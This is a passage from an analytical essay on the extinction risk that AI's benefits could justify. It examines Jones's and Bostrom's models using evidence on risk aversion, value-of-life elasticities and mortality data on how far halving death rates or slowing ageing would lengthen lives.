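A launch with a 30% extinction risk would raise the average person's life expectancy from 40 years to 42. It would more than double the life expectancy of someone with ten years left, from 10 to 21, but a child with 70 years left would lose seven years. If success instead meant 1,400 years for everyone, all three could face a risk of at least 95% without losing life expectancy, and the conflict between young and old would nearly disappear.

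A planner might also give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this would usually favour an earlier launch, partly because poor people can expect to die sooner than rich people. He also considers people's concern for each other. An old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while a young person might prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

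### Objections to leaving out future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today. Häggström is alive today and cares about future generations, so a calculation that leaves them out also leaves out this preference of his. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up an easy retreat. Readers will take the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, but if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

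Bostrom responded to similar criticism in an online discussion of the paper. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth examining separately. He conceded that people might well quote his conclusions without the qualifications. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

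A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until their deaths, most politicians would surely call it a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die any sooner. This reply is strong because even limited concern for humanity's survival can change Bostrom's result.

Suppose the survival of humanity is worth a certain number of extra life-years for each person alive today, and AI affects this value only through the risk of extinction. The limits then change as follows.

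| Value of humanity's survival, in life-years per living person | Limit if people would live 60 more years | Limit if people would live 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 97% |
| 40 | 20% | 94% |
| 400 | 4% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 25% |

If success would add only 20 years, someone who values humanity's survival as much as the remaining lives of everyone alive today would lower the limit from 33% to 20%. If success would let people live 1,400 years, humanity's survival would have to be worth 100 times as much as the remaining lives of everyone alive today for the limit to fall even to 25%.

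Another critic focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also represent the share of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of humanity so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that sacrifice abhorrent. The critic argued that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3% who survived the sacrifice could rebuild.

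Whether the first plan is worse on the total view depends on how far the population would recover. If social norms determined family size, as in one of Alexandrie and Eden's models, the surviving 3% would never catch up, and the expected long-run population would be the same under both plans. If the survivors did recover, the first plan, which risks extinction, would be far worse. Jones's planner treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, which makes no allowance for recovery.

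Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, if its assumptions hold, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a dangerous technology to develop, and that the second plan would leave people with extremely unequal lives even if a lottery chose the survivors.

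### Consent

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom measures people's well-being without asking what they want. He expects most people would find it absurd to risk an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, even at a risk of 1%. Taking the gamble for them anyway would be a form of paternalism. He thinks building superintelligence should require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

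In the online discussion, Bostrom pointed out that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He treats the question of who should decide about AI as separate from how each choice would affect people. That answers the charge that the calculation itself overrides people's wishes. But surgery endangers only the patient who agrees to it, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including the child in the example above, who would lose seven years of life expectancy so that older people could gain.

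## What people's behaviour shows about the falling value of consumption

Whether the planner counts everyone or only people alive today, growth justifies little extinction risk only if γ is well above 1. Jones uses 2 and 3 because many economists do. A coin toss can show what these numbers mean for one person. Heads doubles the person's consumption for life, and tails cuts it for life. With γ = 1, the person would accept the toss as long as tails took less than half of their consumption. The limit falls to a third with γ = 2, to 24% with γ = 3 and to 7% with γ = 10.

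Nobody gets to make such a bet, so economists infer γ from other choices.

### Work, saving and investment

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, starts from how people respond to higher wages. In the simplest case, a person lives entirely on wages. A 1% raise means they earn 1% more dollars per hour, but it also makes them 1% richer, so each dollar does γ% less good. The benefit they get from working an extra hour therefore changes by 1 − γ percent. If γ is 2, that benefit falls by 1%, and people should work noticeably less when wages rise.

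In practice, people cut their hours slightly or not at all. Chetty applies the argument to 33 sets of estimates covering tax changes, lottery winners, married women and the decline in working hours over the past century. The implied γ averages 0.71 and ranges from 0.15 to 1.78.

People might also keep working because a job makes consumption more useful, as when a commuter needs a car. To estimate how large this effect could be, Chetty looks at people who stop working. Their spending falls by less than 10% when they lose a job and by less than 15% when they retire. Allowing for an effect of this size raises the average γ to 0.97. Chetty puts the upper limit for γ at about 2, but his formula gives about 2.6 if we combine the strongest effect he allows with the sharpest decline in hours he considers.

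Investors' choices imply a higher γ. Shares tend to lose value when people are already short of money, so the extra return investors demand for holding them shows how much they dislike risk. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that compare consumption with the returns on assets. The raw estimates have a mean of 23 and a median of 3.8. Researchers and journals favour large, statistically significant results, which pushes published estimates up. After correcting for this, they find a mean of about 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), gives the same figures. The corrected means are all below 10, the value economists most often assume in models of this type.

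Saving behaviour yields yet another estimate of γ. People who dislike uneven consumption won't postpone much spending when interest rates rise. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek, which Elminejad and colleagues cite, found a weak response that corresponds to a γ of about 3.

Jones's utility function uses the same γ for people's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven consumption over time. The decision about AI involves both, because the gains come later and only if humanity survives. If the true values for the two dislikes are about 1 and 3, no single γ describes how people would choose.

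### Life satisfaction, taxes and official rules

A more direct method is to ask people at different incomes how satisfied they are with their lives. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, use six surveys that cover more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their six estimates of γ range from 1.19 to 1.34, and they settle on 1.24 after allowing for the possibility that people use the satisfaction scale unevenly.

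With γ = 1.24, each doubling of consumption adds 85% as much utility as the one before. Utility still has a ceiling, but it is far above today's level. If a year of life has a utility of 6 today (v = 6), the ceiling is 10.2, compared with 7 when γ is 2.

The method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on the scale is the same gain as a step from 8 to 9, and that each step is the same gain for every person. Because the scale stops at 10, reported satisfaction must also level off eventually, whatever people feel.

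Tax schedules are also evidence about γ if we assume that governments want taxes to take the same amount of utility from everyone. With log utility, everyone would then pay the same percentage of their income. With γ = 2, if someone who earns $40,000 pays 20%, someone who earns $160,000 pays 50%. Steeply rising tax rates would therefore indicate a high γ. But Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues against inferring γ directly from a tax schedule, because governments may also want to help the poor for its own sake and may hold top rates down so that people keep working.

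Officials also have to choose a γ when they compare costs and benefits. Britain's Treasury has long used a γ of 1 in its discount rate, which is 1.5% plus γ times an assumed growth rate of 2%. In an article from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), a dollar counts 25 times as much for someone with an income of about $14,000 as for someone with $140,000, which corresponds to a γ of 1.4. The US government issued guidance endorsing weights of this kind in 2023 and revoked it in 2025. Official values mostly reflect officials' reading of the same research, so they add little independent evidence.

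Hammitt's more basic objection to inferring γ from behaviour is that choices show which option a person prefers, but not how much better it is for them. Someone might turn down a gamble because extra money does them little good, or because they dislike risk itself. This is a serious problem for a government deciding whether a dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. It matters less for Jones's planner, since everyone in the model has the same consumption and faces the same gamble. The planner mainly needs to know how people would rank such gambles.

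### Consumption far above today's

A γ that fits present choices may be wrong for the incomes that AI could bring. Fifty times average American consumption is about $2 million a year. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, academics know little about the value of extra income below $14,000 or above $140,000.

Even for a single person, γ can depend on the size of the change. Someone with a mortgage who loses a tenth of their income can't easily spend less on housing, so they have to cut food, travel and other things. After a much larger loss, they would move somewhere cheaper. Chetty (2004) shows in *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* that commitments like a mortgage make utility more curved for moderate changes in income than for large ones. A γ measured on moderate risks would then be too high for a fiftyfold rise in consumption. But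 very rich people might run out of things worth buying, which would make γ higher for them.

To see how much this matters, suppose that γ changes at a consumption of $140,000 a year. The next table uses Jones's other assumptions.

| γ below $140,000 | γ above $140,000 | Cutoff, 10% growth alone | Cutoff, halved death rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 11.6% | 26.9% |
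| 2 | 1 | 15.7% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 36.4% | 28.4% |

Even if research proved that γ is exactly 2 for everyone who consumes less than $140,000, growth could still justify a risk of 15.7%, three times Jones's figure, because utility might be logarithmic above that level. Infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction. If γ were 1 up to $140,000 and 2 above it, the cutoff for growth would be only 11.6%, a third of what log utility gives. The growth cutoff therefore depends heavily on preferences at incomes that few people have ever had, while the longevity cutoff barely changes.

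### What richer people pay for safety

The best test of γ for this purpose is how people trade money against the risk of death, because the planner faces the same kind of choice. The formulas Jones uses predict how that trade changes with income. In dollars, the value of a life-year is

V = v × c = u(c)/u′(c).

Its elasticity, the percentage by which V rises when consumption rises by 1%, is

d log V / d log c = c u′/u − c u″/u′ = 1/v + γ.

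The first term equals 1/v and the second equals γ, both by definition. With v at 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 for log utility (γ = 1) and 2.2 for γ = 2. Someone who consumes twice as much as another person should therefore value a year of life 2.2 times as highly if γ is 1, and 4.3 times as highly if γ is 2. The value of a statistical life should rise in the same proportion if both people have equally long to live and consume the same share of their income.

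Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that the measured elasticities are far too low for this. The studies available to him, which used wages and product prices, put them at 0.5 to 0.6, which he found hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1, let alone with the higher values common in finance.

More data hasn't removed the puzzle. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed 953 estimates from 68 studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. They found that the value of a statistical life has an income elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in other countries. Surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety give similar results. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018), by the same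 economists, puts the elasticity at about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

Comparisons over time give quite different results. Costa and Kahn (2004) estimated the value of a statistical life for American workers in each decade from 1940 to 1980 and found that it rose faster than income. Viscusi and Masterman report the elasticity as 1.5 to 1.7, and others report it as up to 2.0. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, found an even faster rise in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997. They also cite surveys from Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016 that imply an elasticity of 3.0. The table shows the γ that fits each result if v is 6.

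| Comparison | Income elasticity | γ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Workers within the United States | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Workers in other countries | Just above 1.0 | About 0.9 |
| United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5–2.0 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Chengdu, 2005–2016 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Taiwan, 1982–1997, simple comparison | 2–5 | 1.8–4.8 |
| Taiwan, allowing for workers' choice of jobs | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |

If the low figures measured γ, Jones's conclusion about growth would be wrong. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to a γ of 0.83, at which 10% growth would justify an extinction risk of 80%. With an elasticity of 0.6, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for the same growth.

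### Attempts to explain the low elasticities

γ is unlikely to be as low as the American figures imply. An elasticity of 0.6 would put γ at 0.43, and people would then accept a coin toss that either doubled their consumption for life or cut it by two thirds. Something other than γ must be holding the measured elasticity down.

Part of the explanation may be that income is a poor measure of consumption. People save in good years and borrow in bad ones, so consumption varies less than income. If two workers' incomes differ by 10% but their consumption differs by only 7%, an income elasticity of 0.6 means a consumption elasticity of 0.86. That is still far below a γ of 2, which would require the two workers' consumption to differ by less than 3%.

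Evans and Smith (2010), in *Measuring How Risk Tradeoffs Adjust With Income*, suggest that the formula leaves out people's ability to change how much they work. Someone whose spouse falls ill can retire later to cover the medical bills, although a mortgage may limit their options. If people can adjust their hours, the elasticity no longer has to exceed γ, which can explain some of the gap. But Chetty's evidence on how people adjust their hours implies a γ of about 1. Flexible work therefore makes it easier to reconcile the low elasticities with log utility than with a γ of 2.

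Commitments such as mortgages might also explain why researchers find a high γ in financial choices. If people are more averse to moderate risks than to large ones, a γ of 2 or more estimated from such choices is too high for a lasting change in income. The lower estimates of γ would then be more accurate, and would justify taking more risk for growth.

Most of the low estimates compare people or countries with different incomes. Growth from AI would instead raise everyone's income over time, as in the studies of the United States and Chengdu, so comparisons over time may be the right ones. But much else changes over several decades, including the jobs people do.

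In Taiwan, the value of a statistical life rose fivefold in 15 years, while household earnings grew by only 60%. A simple comparison of the two implies an income elasticity well above 1, but Hammitt and colleagues argue that it is biased because workers choose their jobs, and so their level of risk, from those on offer. They first predict which risk each worker would choose and what that choice implies about the value of the worker's life. When they relate these values to household income, the elasticity falls below 1.

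An elasticity of 0.8 would explain a rise of less than 50% in the value of life, so income accounts for only a small part of the fivefold increase. Hammitt and colleagues mention that the workforce grew older, and that dangerous older industries may have had to pay more to keep workers who could move to growing ones. Similar changes could have inflated Costa and Kahn's estimate for the United States, which doesn't correct for them.

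The elasticity also seems to fall as people get richer. An American study that Hammitt and colleagues cite estimated it at 2.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers and 1.2 for the highest-paid tenth. The standard function predicts some decline, because v rises with consumption and 1/v shrinks, but with γ = 2 the elasticity should fall only from 2.4 at a consumption of $20,000 to just over 2.0 at $160,000. The steeper fall in the American study suggests that γ itself is lower for richer people. If γ keeps falling at higher incomes, Jones's constant γ understates what growth would be worth to people who are already rich.

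### The rising share of spending on health

The strongest case for a γ near 2 comes from what countries buy as they get richer. Americans spent about 5% of their resources on health in 1950 and about 15% in 2000. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) explains the increase by the falling value of other consumption relative to extra years of life.

A simplified version of their model shows the connection with v. A person spends h a year on health and c on everything else. Health spending buys a life of x(h) years, each with a utility of u(c), so lifetime utility is x(h) × u(c). The person should move money into health until the last dollar does equally good work in both uses, which happens when

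h/c = η × v(c).

Here η is the percentage by which life gets longer when health spending rises by 1%. If v is 6 and η is 0.03, health spending should be 18% of other consumption, or about 15% of the total.

If incomes grew by 2% a year from 1950 to 2000, consumption other than health rose about 2.4-fold. Health spending as a fraction of that consumption rose 3.3-fold. The formula then implies that v also rose 3.3-fold, if η stayed the same. If v was 6 in 2000, it rose by only 17% under log utility (γ = 1), but 3.1-fold with γ = 2. A γ of about 2 therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise in health spending relative to other consumption.

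The weak point is the assumption that η stayed the same. Doctors in 2000 could treat many diseases that doctors in 1950 could do little about, so an extra dollar may have bought more life than before. If η had tripled, log utility would fit about as well. Health insurance could also have increased spending, since patients care less about the price of treatment when an insurer pays most of it. And medical prices may have risen faster than others, in which case part of the increase in spending bought no additional care.

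Even so, the trend is hard to reconcile with the low elasticities from labour markets. If the value of a life-year rose by only 0.6% for each 1% rise in consumption, v would fall as people got richer. People should then have spent a shrinking share of their income on health, unless treatments improved enough to offset the fall in v. So the health data and the wage data can't both be a simple guide to γ.

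Jones applied the same reasoning to economic growth in *Life and Growth* (2016). New technologies can save lives or, like nuclear weapons, endanger them. As Jones summarises the argument in his AI paper, a society that gets richer may do best to slow growth or redirect innovation towards saving lives. Because the value of life can rise faster than consumption, a technology that kills people would have to deliver ever larger material gains to be worth using.

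The AI model's logic comes from *Life and Growth*, but that paper provides less independent support for γ = 2 than the health data do, because it works out what a society with a high γ should do. A society with log utility would have much less reason to slow down.

### How much risk growth justifies across the estimates

The cutoffs below use Jones's equation with the values of γ from each kind of evidence.

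| Evidence | γ | Cutoff, 10% growth alone | Cutoff, halved death rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, with Chetty's adjustment | 0.97 | 41% | 29% |
| Life satisfaction | 1.24 | 18% | 27% |
| Weights for rich and poor | 1.4 | 12% | 27% |
| Value of life in the United States, 1940–1980 | 1.3–1.8 | 14% to 6% | 27% to 26% |
| Health spending | About 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% |
| Saving | 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% |

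Most of this evidence fits a γ somewhere between 1 and 2. As γ rises from 1 to 2, the extinction risk that growth justifies falls from 36% to 5%. Jones's figure of a few percent is therefore reasonable if γ is about 2 or higher, but people's behaviour doesn't establish that γ is that high. Growiec and Prettner are too confident when they call utility without a ceiling "counterfactual", because Chetty's average and the corrected estimates from economics research are both close to the log case (γ = 1), where utility has no ceiling.

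Growth and a halved death rate justify equal risks when γ is about 1.08, so growth would justify more risk if γ were 1. It would be a mistake to rule out a γ of 1, because much of the evidence lies close to that value. But with the estimate from life satisfaction, or any higher one, the halved death rate justifies more risk. Longevity therefore probably matters more than growth if AI can halve the death rate.

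The size of that gain matters more when γ is low. Ten extra years of life are worth as much as 10% growth if γ is 2, but it would take 48 extra years to match that growth if γ is 1.24. At the lower γ, if an AI helped people live to 120 instead of 100, its medical benefits would be worth less than the consumption it made possible.

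## What mortality data say about halving death rates

In Jones's model, halving the death rate adds 100 years to life expectancy because nobody ages, so anyone saved from one cause of death can expect to live at least another century. In reality, an 80-year-old American has about nine years left on average, so preventing a death at that age adds only about that much. Halving real death rates would therefore lengthen lives far less than it does in the model.

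### Why halving death rates adds about eight years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates grow exponentially with age. They double about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. As a formula, the death rate at age x is

m(x) = a e^(βx),

where a sets the overall level and β is the rate at which risk grows with age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits a β of 0.085 to American men in 2010–2019. The doubling time is ln 2/β, or 8.2 years.

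Halving the death rate at every age gives

½ a e^(βx) = a e^(β(x − ln 2/β)).

If death rates rise exponentially with age at rate β, halving them gives each person the original death rate of someone ln 2/β (about eight) years younger. If medicine did this, a 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has now. But the risk would still double about every eight years, and by 78 it would be back to what it is at 70 today. Life expectancy would therefore rise by about eight years, and a second halving would add roughly another eight.

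The simplest way to turn this into a risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − (old length of life)/(new length of life).

The rule counts every year of life equally, however far in the future, and leaves out economic growth and changes in the number of births. Under this rule, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200 justifies an extinction risk of 50%, as in Jones's example without discounting, while raising it from 80 to 87 justifies a risk of 8%.

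### A check against the American life table

A life table shows how long newborns would live, on average, if a single year's death rates applied throughout their lives. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts American life expectancy at 79.0 years. The chance of dying within a year was 0.39% at age 50, 0.88% at 60, 1.8% at 70, 4.6% at 80 and 13.8% at 90. On average, it doubled with every 7.8 years of age.

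We can calculate the effect of halving these rates from the table, without assuming an exact Gompertz curve. The chance of surviving to a given age is e raised to minus the sum of the death rates up to that age, so halving all the rates replaces each survival chance with its square root. Halving the 2024 rates would raise the share of newborns who reach 80 from 59% to 77%, and the share who reach 100 from 2% to 15%. Adding up the survivors at every age gives a life expectancy of 86.9 years, which is a gain of 7.9 years and implies a cutoff of 9%.

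Life-table entropy is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates at all ages fall by 1%. According to *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)*, it is 0 if everyone dies at the same age and 1 if the death rate is the same at every age, as Jones assumes.

The 2024 American life table has an entropy of about 0.15, so cutting every death rate by 1% would add about 0.15% to life expectancy, or about six weeks. Halving the rates takes 69 successive cuts of 1%, which together add about 10%, again roughly eight years. With an entropy of 1, the same 69 cuts would double life expectancy. Halving American death rates raises life expectancy by the same proportion as lowering Jones's constant rate from 1% to 0.91%.

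### What people of different ages would gain

The 9% applies to a whole life from birth, but people alive today would lose only their remaining years to extinction. The same square-root calculation gives the following results for Americans of different ages.

| Age | Years left now | Years left with halved death rates | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 9% |
| 20 | 59.7 | 67.3 | 11% |
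| 40 | 41.0 | 48.0 | 15% |
| 65 | 19.7 | 25.3 | 22% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30% |

Older people gain fewer years but would accept more risk, because they have less to lose. In Jones's model, age makes no difference.

Discounting at 1% a year lowers the maximum extinction risk acceptable to the 40-year-old from 15% to 12%, because most of the extra years come after 70. Jones's constant death rate gives 25% at the same discount rate, so realistic ageing cuts the acceptable risk by about half. With γ = 2, growth of 10% would by itself justify a risk of about 6% for this 40-year-old. Halved death rates would therefore justify about twice as much risk as growth, compared with five times as much in Jones's model.

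People in poorer countries could gain more because their death rates are higher. Bostrom puts global life expectancy at about 73 years. If AI raised everyone's to the 86.9 years that Americans would have with halved death rates, the cutoff for extinction risk would be 16%. Part of that gain would come from spreading medicine and public health measures that rich countries already have.

### What cures for particular diseases would add

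Demographers can estimate how many years the cures Jones has in mind would add to life expectancy. They remove one cause of death from a life table and leave the others unchanged.

*Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* estimates how much life expectancy would rise if no one died of particular diseases. Life expectancy in the population it covers is 79.4 years, close to the American figure. Eliminating all deaths from cardiovascular disease, including strokes, would add 8.1 years. Eliminating deaths from cancer would add 2.7 years, from respiratory disease 0.9 and from diabetes 0.2.

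A complete cure for cancer would add only a few years to average life expectancy because most people who die of cancer are already fairly old. If a cure prevented one death in five and each person saved lived another 13 years, average life expectancy would rise by only 2.6 years. In Japan, eliminating cancer would have added 3.8 years for men and 2.8 for women in 1995, up from about two years for either sex in 1965, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*.

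Curing cardiovascular disease and cancer together would add more years of life than the sum of the separate gains, because people saved from a heart attack would not then die of cancer. In China the combined gain would be at least 10.8 years, which raises the cutoff to at least 12%. This gain is large by the standards of medicine but much smaller than the 100 years in Jones's model.

The life table also lets us calculate what life expectancy would be if medicine prevented every death before a certain age and left later death rates unchanged. If every American reached 65, for example, life expectancy would be 84.7 years, which is 65 plus the 19.7 years that 65-year-olds have left on average.

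| Change | Life expectancy before | Life expectancy after | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths from cancer (China) | 79.4 | 82.1 | 3% |
| No deaths from cardiovascular disease (China) | 79.4 | 87.5 | 9% |
| No deaths before 20 (United States) | 79.0 | 79.7 | 1% |
| No deaths before 65 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 7% |
| No deaths before 85 | 79.0 | 91.7 | 14% |
| No deaths before 100 | 79.0 | 102.2 | 23% |
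| Ageing at half speed after 30 | 79.0 | 113 | 30% |

Even if nobody died before their hundredth birthday, life expectancy would only just exceed the 100 years that Jones assumes for a world without AI.

### Why large gains require slower ageing

The last row of the table shows the effect of slowing ageing by half after age 30. People's risk of dying would rise at half its present speed, so a 70-year-old would have the death rate of a 50-year-old today, and a 90-year-old that of a 60-year-old. Life expectancy would reach about 113 years, a gain of 34 years, which is more than four times the gain from halving every death rate.

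To double American life expectancy to 158 years, ageing after 30 would have to slow to about a quarter of its present speed. Without slower ageing, death rates at every age would have to halve about ten times, to about a thousandth of today's level. This assumes that death rates keep doubling with age beyond 100. If they level off in extreme old age, a smaller cut would be enough. Some data show such a levelling off, but the low death rates recorded at those ages may partly reflect errors.

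A cutoff of 25% or more for a whole life therefore requires AI to slow or reverse ageing. If AI only cured diseases, however many, people's bodies would still become more likely to fail each year.

### Where the assumed gains come from

Jones picks a halved death rate, which doubles life expectancy in his model, as an example and doesn't derive it from mortality data. He points to AI's existing uses in protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images. These uses make some reduction in mortality plausible, but they don't show that AI would double life expectancy.

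In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also predicts that life expectancy will double. He argues that it almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so another doubling, to 150, would continue the trend. He recognises that the earlier rise came largely from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that the next would require slowing ageing. He cites both drugs that extend the lives of rats and the existence of animals that live for 200 years as evidence that this is possible.

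A change of this size happened in the twentieth century, but that is little evidence about whether it can happen again. At 2024 death rates, 99% of American newborns would reach 20 and 84% would reach 65. Preventing all deaths before 20 would add less than a year to life expectancy, so a second doubling would have to come almost entirely from fewer deaths in old age.

Bostrom's 97% limit is based on a much larger gain in life expectancy than halving death rates would bring. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year. If the rate stayed at 0.07% for life, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Like Jones, he uses a constant death rate, but his is justified because people in his scenario stop ageing.

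The American life table supports his arithmetic, since the death rate at age 20 was 0.071% in 2024. But the result varies greatly with age and sex.

| Death rate held at the level of | Yearly chance of dying | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-year-old | 0.0098% | 10,200 years |
| A 20-year-old woman | 0.038% | 2,600 years |
| A 20-year-old man | 0.103% | 970 years |
| A 30-year-old | 0.127% | 790 years |

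Most deaths at age 20 have external causes, such as accidents, so life expectancy without ageing depends mainly on how safely people live. Bostrom calls an estimate of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many of these deaths. The risk cutoff depends mainly on whether AI could stop ageing at all and hardly on the exact life expectancy, since going from 40 remaining years to 790 already justifies a 95% risk of extinction.

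Bostrom suggests that his modest case, a gain of 20 years, might apply if ageing remained untreated. That would still be a very large gain from curing diseases alone. Halving all death rates would raise American life expectancy at birth by about 8 years, and preventing every death before 100 would raise it by slightly more than 20.

### Recent gains in life expectancy

Past progress offers some evidence about how much ordinary medicine can achieve. In rich countries, life expectancy rose by about three years per decade for most of the twentieth century. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century* (2024), by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues, examines whether this pace continued by comparing death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy.

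Life expectancy in the longest-living populations rose by an average of six and a half years after 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's press release *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is somewhat less than Americans would gain from halving every death rate today. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that progress slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

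Olshansky predicted this in 1990, when he argued that life expectancy was unlikely to pass 85. His explanation, which follows from the Gompertz pattern, is that once most people survive to old age, another disease soon replaces each one that medicine defeats. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the Harvard biologist William Mair pointed out that average life expectancy rose over the period while maximum lifespan did not.

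Olshansky describes the limit on human longevity as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks research on ageing could break through it. The paper calls radical life extension implausible unless new technologies affect ageing itself. Amodei and Bostrom expect AI to produce such technologies, so the study is evidence against large gains from curing diseases but not against large gains from slowing ageing.

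*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) also finds a slowdown. It follows people born in the same year in 23 rich countries and forecasts their future death rates, rather than using the death rates of a single calendar year. Between the generations born in 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each later year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

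Andrade and colleagues use six forecasting methods and find that the gain in life expectancy from one birth year to the next falls to between 0.22 and 0.29 years for people born from 1939 to 2000. They forecast that none of these generations will live to 100 on average. In Switzerland, which often has the highest life expectancy, smaller survival gains among children under five account for 54% of the slowdown, and smaller gains among everyone under 20 account for 70%. These parts of the slowdown have already happened, so they don't depend on the forecasts.

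The forecasts for older ages could be too pessimistic. Some of the methods underestimated how long earlier generations would live, although not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. So Andrade and colleagues also tried doubling the forecast pace of improvement at every age. Even then, life expectancy in Switzerland rose by only 0.32 years per year of birth, compared with 0.52 for the generations born from 1900 to 1938.

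*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) accepts that progress has slowed but gives reasons for optimism. Life expectancy is still rising in leading regions such as northern Italy and parts of Spain. In the 1960s, many people thought progress was nearly over because rich countries had almost eliminated infectious diseases, but deaths from cardiovascular disease then fell sharply. The paper suggests that better prevention and treatment of cancer and dementia could have a similar effect. Human lifespans have also repeatedly passed limits that earlier researchers proposed with sound arguments.

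This history is a good reason to distrust any fixed ceiling on life expectancy, including Olshansky's 85 years. But the fall in cardiovascular deaths added years rather than decades, and eliminating the remaining ones would add only about eight more years in a population like China's. Another similar advance could keep life expectancy rising but still leave it far below 150.

These studies cannot show whether AI will slow ageing, because they extrapolate from a period in which nothing slowed it. They are more informative about the world without AI. If ordinary medicine adds only two or three years of life for each later decade of birth, and large gains require treatments for ageing that do not yet exist, lifespans are unlikely to double soon without AI. Most of the benefit of doubling them would then be due to AI.

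## How people value longer lives and a risk shared by everyone

Even if AI could double lifespans, people might value the second half of their lives less than the first. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubled their remaining lifespan and tails killed them immediately, and that they might refuse even if heads also paid $10,000. But if people valued every year of life equally and did not discount the future, the toss would be fair, and the $10,000 would make it worth taking.

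One way to describe this reluctance is to give a life of T more years a value of T^(1−k). The curvature k plays the same role for years of life as γ does for consumption. If k is 0, every year counts the same. If k is 0.5, a life has to be four times as long to be worth twice as much. Without discounting, raising someone's remaining years from T₀ to T₁ then justifies a risk of

δ* = 1 − (T₀/T₁)^(1−k).

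For a doubling from 40 years to 80 with k = 0.26, the formula gives 1 − 0.5^0.74, or 40%. The table shows the results for gains of different sizes.

| Years left, without and with AI | k = 0 | k = 0.26 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 and 48 (a 40-year-old American, death rates halved) | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| 40 and 60 | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| 40 and 80 | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 40 and 1,400 | 97% | 93% | 83% |

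Curvature has the smallest relative effect when the gains are most extreme. The formula treats lifespans as certain, but it also holds for life expectancies if death rates are constant, as in Jones's model, because uncertainty about the time of death changes the value of both futures by the same factor, which cancels out.

### How health economists measure the value of years

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how people weigh length of life against health. A patient chooses between living with an illness and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. The researcher varies the odds until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that happens at an 80% chance of success, a year with the illness is worth 0.8 of a healthy year. Risking extinction for longer lives is a gamble of the same form, except that success brings extra years of life instead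 of better health.

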